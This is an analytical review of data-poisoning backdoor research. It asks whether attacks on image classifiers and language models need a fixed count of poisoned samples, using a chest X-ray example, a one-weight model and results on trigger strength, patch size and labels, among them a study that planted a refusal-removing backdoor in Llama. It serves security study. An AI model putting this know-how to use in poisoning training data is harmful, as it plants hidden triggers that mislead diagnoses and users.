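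### What repeated exposure can explain

Abtahi calculates that 250 poisoned samples, repeated over a typical 3 to 5 epochs, give the network 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset.

The arithmetic is right if developers train for the same number of epochs on every dataset, but they may instead have a fixed amount of computing time. Suppose they have time to process 1,000,000 images in total, counting repeats. With a dataset of 10,000 images, they can train for 100 epochs, which gives 25,000 exposures to the 250 poisoned images. With a dataset of 1,000,000, they can train for only one epoch, which gives 250 exposures. When computing time is fixed, the number of exposures depends on the poisoned share of the dataset.

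Whether a backdoor forms depends on how much each exposure to a poisoned sample changes the network and how much of that change remains when training ends. The number of exposures is therefore not enough to predict it, even when the number of epochs is fixed.

### A model with one weight

The illustrative model below uses convenient values that do not describe any real classifier. It assumes a network that already handles clean images and has one new weight, w, to learn. This weight multiplies the output of a trigger detector, which is s (the trigger's strength) when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The trigger therefore adds z = ws to the score for the target label. The rest of the image contributes a score c, which is positive if the image looks like the target class and negative if it does not. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts the total score c + z into the probability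 of the target label.

Most developers also use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step and so discourages very large weights. Its strength is λ. The parts of the loss that involve w are then

(m/N) · log(1 + e^−(c + ws)) + (λ/2) · w²

Training has converged when a small change in w no longer lowers this loss, which happens when

λw = s · (m/N) · σ(−(c + z))

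On the left is the pull of weight decay. On the right is the push from the poisoned images, which fades as the network grows confident, because σ(−(c + z)) is the probability it still gives to the other class. Multiplying both sides by s/λ gives the trigger's score:

z = s² · (m/λN) · σ(−(c + z))

Since z is on both sides, the equation needs a numerical solution. The table gives solutions for m = 250 and λ = 0.0005. The last column is for a test image whose content scores −3, with the trigger applied at the same strength as in training. Without the trigger, that image has a 5% probability of receiving the target label.

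| Dataset size (N) | Trigger strength (s) | Content score of the poisoned images (c) | Trigger's score (z) | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 2.8 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 1 | −3 (dirty label) | 5.2 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | +3 (clean label) | 0.95 | 11% |

After convergence, the equation depends on m and N only through the poisoning rate, m/N. The same 250 poisoned images give a score of 2.8 in the smaller dataset and 0.22 in the larger one. The additional clean images don't contain the trigger, but they weaken the backdoor by reducing the poisoned images' weight in the average loss while the strength of weight decay stays the same. A trigger ten times as strong makes up for a dataset a hundred times as large, because the equation squares trigger strength.

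Early in training, the number of poisoned images matters more. Each exposure to a poisoned image adds about (η/B) · s² · σ(−(c + z)) to the trigger's score, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and B is the number of images in a batch. This expression does not contain N, but weight decay also removes a fraction ηλ of the weight at every step, and a larger dataset has more steps per epoch. With dirty labels, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, five epochs give the 250 poisoned images 1,250 exposures at either dataset size. The trigger's score then reaches about 0.9 at N = 10,000 (about 400 steps) and about 0.4 at N = 1,000,000 (about 39,000 steps). Neither would overturn a content score of −3, so 1,250 exposures are too few in this example.

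λ sets how long the number of poisoned images mainly determines the score. If developers divided λ by 100 when their dataset grew a hundredfold, the converged score would return to 2.8. With no weight decay, the score would keep rising, more and more slowly, for any number of poisoned images.

### Dirty and clean labels in the model

The last two rows of the table quantify the weaker association that clean labels produce. With c = −3, the network initially gives the target label a probability of only 5%, so the gradient stays large until the trigger outweighs the content. With c = +3, that probability is already 95%, so the gradient is small from the start.

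To get the target label on a marked X-ray with a content score of −3, an attacker needs a trigger score above 3. At N = 10,000 and s = 1, this takes 30 poisoned images with dirty labels, or about 6,000 with clean labels, which is more than half of the dataset. The exact ratio applies only to this model, but it shows how strongly the label can affect the number of images required. Experiments on label choice can test the direction of the effect.

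The converged dirty-label attack needs 0.3% of the training images to be poisoned, which is 30 images at N = 10,000 and 3,000 at N = 1,000,000. With 250 poisoned images, it works in datasets of up to about 83,000 images and fails in larger ones. Someone who tested those 250 images in datasets of 10,000 and 50,000 would see the attack succeed in both and might wrongly conclude that dataset size makes no difference.

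The model leaves out at least three things that could change these numbers. It starts with a trigger detector, while a real network has to learn one from the poisoned images. It also cannot memorise, while a large network can lower the loss on a poisoned X-ray by using details of that one image, such as the outline of the patient's ribs, without learning anything about the square. Finally, it ignores augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and rotating of training images. If random crops cut off the corner half of the time, only 625 of the 1,250 exposures include the square, and in the other 625 the network trains on an ordinary pneumonia X-ray with a wrong label.

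### Proofs that the count can be enough

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved that a fixed number of poisoned samples can create a backdoor however many clean samples there are. They consider a learner that always finds a rule with no errors on its training set. Their trigger leaves alone every feature that clean images use and changes at least one that clean images never use, like the corner that was dark in every original digit in the *BadNets* experiment. The number of dirty-labelled samples that suffices is then proportional to

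(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of marked images on which the attack may fail, δ is the probability that an unlucky draw of samples spoils it, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different rules the learner can represent. The dataset size does not appear.

The learner must find a rule that fits every poisoned sample. A rule that ignores the trigger on 10% of marked images has a probability of only 0.9²⁵⁰, or about 4 in a trillion, of fitting 250 random poisoned samples. But a more flexible learner has more such rules to choose from, and one of them might fit by chance, so the number of poisoned samples required grows with V.

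For images, this number is very large. A linear classifier of X-rays with 224 × 224 pixels has a V of about 50,000. With ε = 10%, the formula gives about 500,000 poisoned images, before any constant factor. The proof shows that the sufficient number need not depend on N, but it does not support the range of 100 to 500.

Manoj and Blum also proved a converse, that no attack can meet their criteria if the learner has zero memorization capacity for the triggers available to the attacker. They define this capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a learner can attach arbitrary labels without changing its answers on clean data. For example, a linear classifier has zero capacity if its boundary must pass through a fixed point and its clean data fill a solid region around that point. Any change to the boundary that accommodates the trigger then changes the answer for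 some clean inputs too. Convolutional networks have millions of weights and probably have excess capacity, although this result does not measure how much.

Assuming that the learner fits the training data perfectly is a strong assumption, because weight decay and early stopping both work against it. In another theorem, Manoj and Blum limit the size of the weights and assume a trigger smaller than the gap between the two clean classes. Given enough poison, no classifier within that limit can reach zero training loss. As in the one-weight model, the result depends partly on the weight limit and the trigger's strength relative to it, though the theorem does not prove that the backdoor fails.

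*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption of a perfect fit. It finds that three factors together determine a backdoor's effect: the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. The role of the poisoning rate seems to contradict the idea that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough regardless of dataset size. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the result as follows. The error on inputs carrying the trigger is at most roughly the model's error on the poisoned data distribution divided by the poisoning rate, where error means the distance from the best possible predictions. With 250 poisoned images, dividing by the poisoning rate multiplies the model's error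 by 40 at N = 10,000 and by 4,000 at N = 1,000,000.

But more data also reduces the error being multiplied. In simple statistical models, this error is A/N for some constant A, so multiplying it by N/m gives A/m, which does not depend on the dataset size. If the error falls more slowly, as it often does for complicated models, the poisoning rate still has some effect. The theorem is therefore compatible with an attack needing a fixed number of poisoned samples, a fixed share of the dataset, or something in between.

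Theory for convolutional networks gives a similar range. Peinemann and colleagues describe an earlier analysis, based on artificial images made of random patches, in which the number of poisoned samples required lies somewhere between staying constant and growing in proportion to the training set.

### How far a stronger trigger can replace numbers

Peinemann and colleagues took the exchange between strength and number to its limit and proved that a single poisoned sample can be enough. Their attacker knows the size of the training set, the training method and the largest possible size of a clean input, but no individual training sample. For a linear classifier, the attack succeeds with high probability if the poisoned sample's strength r satisfies

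r > ½ · (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C))

R is the size of the largest clean input, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. C is the weight of the training loss relative to weight decay, and τ is an upper limit on how much any clean input overlaps with the poisoned direction. If there is no overlap (τ = 0), the condition reduces to r > 1/√C, which does not depend on N. This is consistent with the missing-counterevidence argument.

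With a small overlap, the required size of the poisoned sample again depends strongly on N. If R = 1, C = 1 and τ = 0.02, the sample has to be about 200 times as large as the largest clean input at N = 10,000, and about 20,000 times as large at N = 1,000,000. An X-ray file has a maximum brightness, so no valid image could come close to either size. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, and Peinemann and colleagues report that much weaker samples succeeded on real datasets. They state that they did not study whether a defence would detect such a sample.

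Their loss sums the errors on all training samples, whereas the one-weight model averages them, which helps explain why proofs in this field can seem to disagree. With a sum, extra clean images do not reduce a poisoned image's influence relative to weight decay. This is the same as setting λ to 1/(CN) in the one-weight model. The product λN is then constant, so the poison count alone determines the trigger's score. Network training usually sets weight decay against an average over each batch, so the version that depends on the poisoning rate is closer to common practice.

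These linear results all assume fixed features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed what happens when a network can adapt its features to the trigger. They compared a linear classifier with one that also has a quadratic unit, which squares its input. In the linear classifier, the trigger's effect is proportional to the poisoning rate times the square of the trigger's strength, as in the one-weight model. In the other classifier, training on poisoned data gives the quadratic unit a weight proportional to the rate times strength squared, and the unit squares the trigger again at test time. The effect is therefore proportional to the rate times the fourth power of strength. If the poisoning rate falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong to have the same effect on the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong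 on the feature-learning one.

In either case, the attack is hard to detect from clean accuracy, which changes in proportion to the square of the poisoning rate and so barely changes when the rate is small. The analysis also shows that the attack success rate has a limit below 100%, even for an extremely strong trigger, because natural variation between images makes the trigger fail on some marked images. For classes that an unpoisoned model separates with 93% accuracy, the limit is about 98.5%.

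To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik drew 10,000 artificial samples at a time from distributions matched to pairs of classes in three image collections, and poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class. The required trigger strengths followed the predicted exponents. On digits, with 1% of the class poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic unit and 15% without it. They also trained neural networks. At every poisoning rate they tried, attacking a network that learned features took a weaker trigger than attacking one with frozen features.

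Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) that the number of poisoned documents needed to compromise a language model barely depends on the size of its dataset. In the formula, feature learning makes large datasets much easier to poison than linear theory suggests, but dataset size still matters. If the trigger stays the same, a constant effect requires a constant poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned images has to grow with the dataset. If the number stays the same while the dataset grows from 10,000 to a million, the trigger has to become 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik's experiments can't test the effect of dataset size, because the training set always had 10,000 samples. Their lowest poisoning rate, 1% of one class, is also 20 times the rate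 of 250 poisoned images in a balanced two-class dataset of a million.

Making the trigger stronger in the training images can also weaken the attack. An attacker may be able to draw a very bright square on the training images but only a faint one on a patient's scan. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test trigger at a fixed strength and varied the strength of the training trigger in linear models with weight decay, including a logistic model. As the training trigger got stronger, attack success rose and then fell. They saw the same pattern, averaged over 25 runs per setting, in ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, when they poisoned 5% of a two-class photo dataset with a tiny corner patch.

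The one-weight model reproduces the effect. At N = 1,000,000 with c = 0, training with s = 10 gives a score of 2.8 only if the test trigger also has strength 10. With a test trigger of strength 1, the score is z/s, which rises from 0.22 for s = 1 to a peak of 0.37 near s = 3.5, then falls to 0.28 for s = 10 and 0.15 for s = 30. A very strong training trigger lets the network fit the poisoned images with a tiny weight, so a faint trigger at test time has little effect. Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy increased with the strength of the training trigger, because the network could separate the poisoned images more easily and they interfered less with the rest of its learning.

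The placement of the trigger also matters. Flynn and colleagues showed that, for a given strength, the most effective trigger changes the images in the direction in which clean images vary least. Wang, Kundu and colleagues similarly found that the best direction is the one in which clean examples become rare most quickly, and that an arbitrarily faint trigger can work if clean images do not vary at all in some direction. Seddik and Seddik write the opposite, that a trigger works more easily where the images already vary a lot, but their formula divides the trigger by that variation, which gives the same result as the other two analyses. All three therefore fit the missing-counterevidence argument. A mark in a part of the X-ray that is always black has no competing examples, while one that resembles ordinary side markers has many.

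### A limit for the best possible training method

The results so far concern ordinary training. Wang, Levine and Feizi asked how many poisoned samples the best possible training method could withstand in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). They conjecture that if the most data-efficient method needs n clean samples to classify a given test image accurately, then no method can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, where "about" allows for an unspecified constant factor.

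For example, suppose that recognising pneumonia takes at least 1,000 clean X-rays. With the constant set to 1, the limit is 10 poisoned images in a dataset of 10,000, and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. No training method could withstand an attack with 250 images in the smaller dataset, but one might in the larger dataset.

If 1,000 X-rays are enough to learn the task, a developer could in principle train on a random 1,000 and ignore the rest. If 250 images in a dataset of 10,000 are poisoned, such a sample contains 25 poisoned images on average and almost certainly contains at least one. If the dataset has a million images and 250 are still poisoned, the average is 0.25, and the sample has about a 78% chance of containing none.

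Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the rule for three simplified tasks. In one, the images fall into k perfectly separated groups and the learner only has to match each group to its label. The learner needs a number of clean samples proportional to k, and an attacker who controls about 1/k of the dataset can defeat any learning method. The other two tasks are memorising the labels of unrelated inputs and separating classes that form round clouds of points. The rule remains unproven for realistic images. It also assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove training samples as well as insert them, which is more than a contributor to a hospital dataset can usually do.

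The conjecture can be true even if a fixed number of poisoned samples defeats ordinary training, because the two statements concern different methods. Wang, Levine and Feizi cite earlier work by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which suggests that a defence exists whenever the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset. Some method should therefore withstand a fixed number if the dataset is large enough. Manoj and Blum proved that a fixed number succeeds at every dataset size, but their learner has to fit every sample it receives, including those with false labels. Ordinary training is closer to that learner. It uses the whole dataset at once, so all 250 poisoned images act on the same weights, and it does not discount a rule because only 250 images support it. To tolerate more poisoned samples as the dataset grows, developers would have to train differently, for instance by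 training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions by vote.

The limit applies to each test image separately, and it is lower for images that are hard to learn. Suppose a disease appears in one X-ray out of 500, and even the best method needs 100 examples to recognise it. Collecting those examples takes about 50,000 X-rays, so n is 50,000. With the constant again set to 1, a dataset of a million could tolerate only about 20 poisoned images for that disease, and 250 would be too many for any training method.

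## Experiments that vary the size of the dataset

To find out whether dataset size affects an attack, researchers have to keep the number of poisoned images the same and change only the number of clean ones. In the pneumonia example, they would put the same 250 marked X-rays into training sets of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 images, train new classifiers on each, and compare the attack success rates. A rate that stayed near 90% would show that the extra clean images make no difference over that range, while a falling rate would show that they weaken the attack.

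An experiment that varies dataset size needs more than one poison count, including counts small enough for the attack to fail at some dataset sizes, because an attack far above its threshold can weaken considerably before its ASR drops. It also helps to include pairs with the same poisoning rate, such as 100 poisoned images in 10,000 and 1,000 in 100,000. The two attacks should do equally well if only the rate matters, but the one with 1,000 poisoned images should do better if only the count matters.

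Researchers also have to state whether they held epochs or training steps constant. With constant steps, the network processes each poisoned image fewer times as the dataset grows. Holding epochs constant keeps that number the same, which favours the claim that dataset size is irrelevant.

### Image–caption models trained on up to 3 million pictures

The closest experiment on images is in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). It attacked CLIP, a model that learns from pictures with captions instead of labels. CLIP contains two networks. One, here the convolutional network ResNet-50, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing its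 embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model hasn't trained on any labels.

The trigger was a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch in the upper left corner, covering about 0.5% of the picture. The poisoned pictures had captions that described the target class, so this was the counterpart of a dirty-label attack. With 300 poisoned pictures in a dataset of 3 million captioned pictures, the ASR in zero-shot classification was about 50%. The poison did not significantly reduce zero-shot accuracy on ordinary pictures.

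An ASR of 50% is a serious failure, but it is below the 70% to 95% that Abtahi lists for convolutional networks. The attack could also stop working if the model were used differently. For example, a hospital might train a small classifier on the model's embeddings, using its own labelled scans. Carlini and Terzis tried this with 50,000 clean, labelled photographs and found that the new classifier could be safe even where zero-shot classification was vulnerable. They leave the reason to future work.

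Each ASR came from 32 trained models, and the three poisoning rates they tried took about 10,000 hours of graphics processor time. For the tests of dataset size they switched to a cheaper measure, with eight models per point:

backdoor z-score = (mean similarity of marked pairs − mean similarity of unmarked pairs) / (standard deviation of similarity among unmarked pairs)

Similarity here means how closely the embeddings of two randomly chosen pictures point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Two unmarked pictures typically had a similarity of 0.1. After an attack with 300 poisoned pictures, two marked ones had a similarity of 0.78, about five standard deviations higher. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the variance, which is probably a slip. Five standard deviations imply a standard deviation of about 0.14, and dividing by its square would give a score of about 37.)

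The z-score measures whether the patch gives unrelated pictures similar embeddings. It does not measure whether the model assigns them the target label, although Carlini and Terzis found that two pictures are much more likely to end up in the same class when their embeddings are similar. Their paper uses z-scores to describe "attack success" as steady across dataset sizes. They measured the 50% attack success rate only on the full dataset.

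They then cut the dataset down in stages from 3 million pictures to 50,000 while keeping 300 or 75 poisoned ones.

| Dataset size (N) | Rate with m = 300 | Effect | Rate with m = 75 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.6% | strong | 0.15% | strong |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | strong | 0.0075% | strong |
| 2,000,000 | 0.015% | strong | 0.00375% | weaker |
| 3,000,000 | 0.01% | strong | 0.0025% | weaker |

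All models trained for 30 epochs, so each poisoned image appeared 30 times in training at every dataset size. The number of training steps rose with dataset size, from about 1,500 to about 88,000.

With 300 poisoned pictures, a 60-fold increase in the size of the dataset made no significant difference. Carlini and Terzis call this surprising and suggest that, once an attacker has inserted enough poisoned pictures, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. But the number of poisoned pictures is not all that matters, because the attack with the same 75 pictures worked less well in a dataset of 2 million than in one of 1 million.

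Both columns would also fit a fixed threshold for the poisoning rate, somewhere between 0.00375% and 0.0075%. The attack with 75 poisoned pictures passed through that range as the dataset grew from 1 to 2 million pictures. The attack with 300 stayed above it, with a rate of 0.01% at 3 million, the largest dataset tested. Such a threshold would show up in that attack only at a dataset size between 4 and 8 million.

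Carlini and Terzis used their larger dataset, which had 15 million images, only for targeted attacks on single images. Poisoning 3 of 3 million samples succeeded 40% of the time, while poisoning 15 of 15 million, the same proportion, succeeded 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned samples mattered, 15 should have succeeded more often than 3. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in more than size, but it does not support the idea that the number of poisoned samples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. Training one model took about 600 hours of processor time on the larger dataset and 100 on the smaller one, which may be why they did not repeat the backdoor tests on the larger one.

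The size of the model had a larger effect than the size of the dataset. Models with 1 million parameters (adjustable weights) never learned the backdoor. At 5 million, results varied between training runs, with z-scores as far apart as 0.3 and 5.4. At 30 million, every score lay between 5.1 and 5.9. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether a few hundred poisoned images are harmful, depending on the size of the network they used.

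The patch also had to reach a minimum size. With 75 poisoned images among 3 million, 2 × 2 pixel patches failed, and 4 × 4 patches began to work. The effect grew significantly as patches increased to 16 × 16, but 32 × 32 patches were no better and perhaps slightly worse.

### Language models with 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, released in October 2025, is the largest test of the idea that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays fixed as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions among the ordinary text. These were meant to create a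 backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

The researchers trained 72 models, three in each of 24 configurations. They measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity increased by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100.

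In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so their greater ability to learn the backdoor could have offset the dilution of the poisoned samples. To separate the two effects, they also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack was about as effective in each case, but these experiments cover only a fourfold range of data for each model size.

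Even within that narrow range, the results count against a simple threshold for the poisoning rate. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens. In the 600-million-parameter model, the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the smallest dataset (0.0028% of 6 billion tokens) but succeeded with 250 in the largest (0.00175% of 24 billion tokens). A threshold for the rate alone can't explain why a higher rate failed and a lower one succeeded, a pattern that doesn't appear in Carlini and Terzis's results.

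In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had processed, not on how much clean text came between them. The attack needed more poisoned samples when they made up 10% to 50% of a batch. The researchers suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data for an attack to succeed. This would matter little for the 250 poisoned X-rays, which make up only 2.5% of an average batch even in a dataset of 10,000.

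The fine-tuning experiments cover the widest range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples for one epoch, again with the switch to German as the backdoor. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the ASR to pass 80%. If the attack required a constant proportion of poisoned examples, one that needed 50 in 1,000 would need 5,000 in 100,000.

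The researchers found the same pattern in an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a backdoor that made it stop refusing harmful requests. In this test, however, the extra clean data consisted only of harmless requests. For every poisoned example, they included one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. A growing collection of X-rays, by contrast, would also contain more correctly labelled cases of pneumonia.

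Training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. Even if that number stays constant across dataset sizes, it can change severalfold when a developer changes one setting. On 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number needed for an 80% attack success rate from 20 to 90.

The word "near" in the title also matters. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to the fine-tuning results in which the number of poisoned examples needed grows with dataset size n roughly as log log n. For the Llama model, the formula is

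ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where β is the number of poisoned examples. An ASR of 80% then takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. Growth this slow would make no practical difference, but the researchers caution that many other formulas fit the same data. The one for GPT-3.5-turbo shows the problem. It puts the number needed for 80% at 32 to 37, fewer than the 50 to 90 that the runs themselves required.

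Later work on text found similar results over smaller ranges of dataset size. *SilentCall* (2026) found in 161 fine-tuning runs that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the training data, determined whether a language model learned a backdoor. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to poison a text classifier with training sets of about 8,000 to 33,000 examples.

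### What carries over to X-rays

These experiments make the claim about medical images more plausible. The triggers used for both kinds of model hardly ever appear in ordinary data, so clean samples should do little to weaken the backdoors. Carlini and Terzis also used a convolutional network and a visible patch, much like the bright square in the pneumonia example.

The sample counts from the language-model study do not apply directly to image classifiers, because a "sample" provides a different amount of training in each case. Each of the 250 poisoned documents contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The model had to predict every token, so the documents supplied roughly 160,000 training targets in total. A poisoned X-ray supplies one label each time the network processes it, so 250 X-rays supply 7,500 labels over 30 epochs. Anthropic, which took part in the language-model study, limits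 the finding to the study's experimental setup and to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

CLIP is closer to a medical classifier, but it learns from captions instead of labels. In a diagnostic network trained on labels, a false label acts directly on the outputs for "pneumonia" and "normal". In CLIP, a false caption can change the embedding of the picture or of the caption, and the attacker benefits only if the picture's embedding changes. Carlini and Terzis therefore consider CLIP harder to attack than a supervised classifier. However, they needed to poison a far smaller share of the training set than the roughly 1% used in earlier clean-label attacks on supervised classifiers. This comparison does not show which type of model is easier to poison, because their own attack was in effect a dirty-label one.

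The order of the training data also differs. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, later training on clean data reduced the ASR to nearly zero. An image classifier trained for many epochs on shuffled data processes the poisoned images in every epoch, including the last, so the clean data has less opportunity to undo their effect. If a hospital took a classifier trained on pooled data and continued training it on its own clean scans, the training order would be closer to that of the language-model experiment.

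### Constant over the range tested

In Carlini and Terzis's CLIP experiment, the results for both 75 and 300 poisoned pictures did not change significantly over a 20-fold range of dataset sizes, up to one million pictures. With 75 poisoned pictures, the result did change when the dataset grew by another million. If the experiment had stopped at one million, Carlini and Terzis might naturally have concluded that dataset size makes no difference.

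The theory predicts that the number of poisoned samples matters as long as weight decay has had little effect, and that the poisoning rate matters once training has converged. Language models trained on each poisoned document only once should be closer to the first case, and the results fit that prediction. CLIP was trained for 30 epochs with weight decay, and its results with 75 pictures look more like the second case or something in between.

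A flat result alone does not show that a model is in the first regime. In Seddik and Seddik's formula for a model that learns features, the backdoor's effect depends on the poisoning rate and the trigger, and the number of poisoned images has no separate influence. The effect is proportional to E/(E + 4), where E is the poisoning rate times the fourth power of the trigger's strength, so halving E changes the effect little when E is well above 4. The table below applies the formula to the dataset sizes in the CLIP experiment. It assumes two classes that an unpoisoned model separates with 93% accuracy, and an invented trigger strength that gives E = 1,200 when 300 of 50,000 images are poisoned.

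| Dataset size (N) | ASR with m = 300 | ASR with m = 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 97% | 92% |
| 3,000,000 | 94% | 70% |

The pattern resembles what Carlini and Terzis observed, although only the rate matters in this calculation. With 300 images, the ASR falls by 4 points while the dataset grows 60-fold, a drop that a study with a few models per point could easily miss. The formula does not describe CLIP, and its agreement with the experiment proves little because the trigger strength could be chosen freely. But it shows that a long plateau can occur even when the ASR depends on the rate.

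The language-model results are harder to explain this way, because a higher poisoning rate failed where a lower one succeeded in the same model, and because the threshold for fine-tuning stayed nearly the same over a 100-fold range of dataset sizes. For text, these results support a constant threshold over the range tested, but they don't establish that it holds "regardless of dataset size".

The result for images is narrower. In one type of image–caption model, trained for 30 epochs with one trigger, 300 poisoned pictures had about the same effect in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million. This is the best available support for Abtahi's claim, which concerns a dataset of one million images. But with only 75 poisoned pictures, the effect weakened as the dataset grew, and the experiment did not involve diagnosis, medical images or a classifier trained on labels.

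### No matching test of a supervised image classifier

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the dataset size while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed in an image classifier trained on labeled images, medical or otherwise. This is the main gap in the evidence for the claim.

Several studies varied the poisoning rate or the size of the dataset, but none varied the size while keeping the number of poisoned images fixed. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% on a collection of 50,000 small photographs. This amounts to 50 to 5,000 poisoned images, which covers the claimed range, but the number rose with the rate because the dataset size was fixed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) likewise compared rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, using a single random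 seed. Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the size of the dataset but kept the rate at 1%, and found no consistent trend.

Medical studies have mostly focused on other questions. *Poisoned Lung* (2026), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, compares three kinds of trigger (a patch, a slight warping of the image, and a change to its frequency content) on the collection of chest X-rays that Nwadike and colleagues used. It reports which triggers work and which survive a defence, but not how many poisoned images a larger collection would require.

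Researchers could run the missing test without unusual resources. That collection has 112,120 X-rays, enough for training sets of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 with some patients held back for testing. Researchers could insert 30, 100 or 300 poisoned images into each set, then train models once with the number of epochs held constant and once with the number of steps held constant. Five models for each combination of size, count and training schedule would require 90 poisoned models, plus 30 unpoisoned controls. Three of the pairings of size and count would have a poisoning rate of about 0.3% (30 images in 10,000, 100 in 30,000 and 300 in 100,000), and comparing them would separate the effect of count from that of rate.

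Even this experiment would cover only a tenfold range. To reach the million images in the claim, researchers would have to pool several hospital collections, and the mix of scanners, patient groups and labelling practices would then change along with the size of the dataset. They could limit that problem by drawing the smaller training sets at random from the pooled collection.

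## Experiments on trigger design and label choice

Most experiments on poisoned image classifiers vary the attack but keep the training set the same size, so they show how many poisoned images different attacks need but not whether dataset size matters. Many use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, with 5,000 in each of ten classes such as frogs and trucks. On CIFAR-10, the number of poisoned images needed ranges from 20 to about 3,500, depending largely on the trigger and on whether the poisoned images have false labels.

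### Kinds of trigger

The bright square in the pneumonia example is a patch, a pattern that covers a few pixels and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Other triggers cover the whole image, such as regular stripes or a slight warping. A blended trigger mixes a second picture into the first at low opacity. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, uses a picture of Hello Kitty as an example. A trigger can also be a real object in front of the camera, like the yellow note that Gu and colleagues stuck on a stop sign. In *Narcissus* (2022), Zeng, Pan and colleagues report what they believe is the first clean-label attack to work reliably with a trigger on physical objects.

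A whole-image trigger usually changes every pixel slightly, instead of changing a few pixels a lot as a patch does. Faint triggers are harder for a person to notice, but the network may need more examples to learn them.

### Size, contrast and position of a patch

Before their review of defences, Abad and colleagues measured the effects of these properties in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023). They trained more than 11,000 backdoored models, all with dirty labels, and poisoned 0.5% to 2% of the training images, or 250 to 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks with most layers frozen, as medical developers often do.

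The size of the patch mattered more than the poisoning rate. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, widening a black square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate (ASR) on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. The larger square covered only 0.64% of the image. A higher poisoning rate could raise the ASR a lot with small patches but made almost no difference with large ones.

The comparison between patch size and poisoning rate is fair because patch area and poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four. In the one-weight model, the two would have equal effects, since the square of a patch's strength is proportional to its area. In the experiment, enlarging the patch had a greater effect than that model predicts.

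Contrast could have an even larger effect. On another network, GoogLeNet, 250 poisoned images with a small black square gave an ASR of about 10%, while the same number with a white square gave almost 90%. Abad and colleagues' printed ASR formula does not exclude test images that already belong to the target class, so in a set with ten equally sized classes, 10% probably means that no backdoor formed. On handwritten digits, a black square in the corner also worked poorly because the corners were already black.

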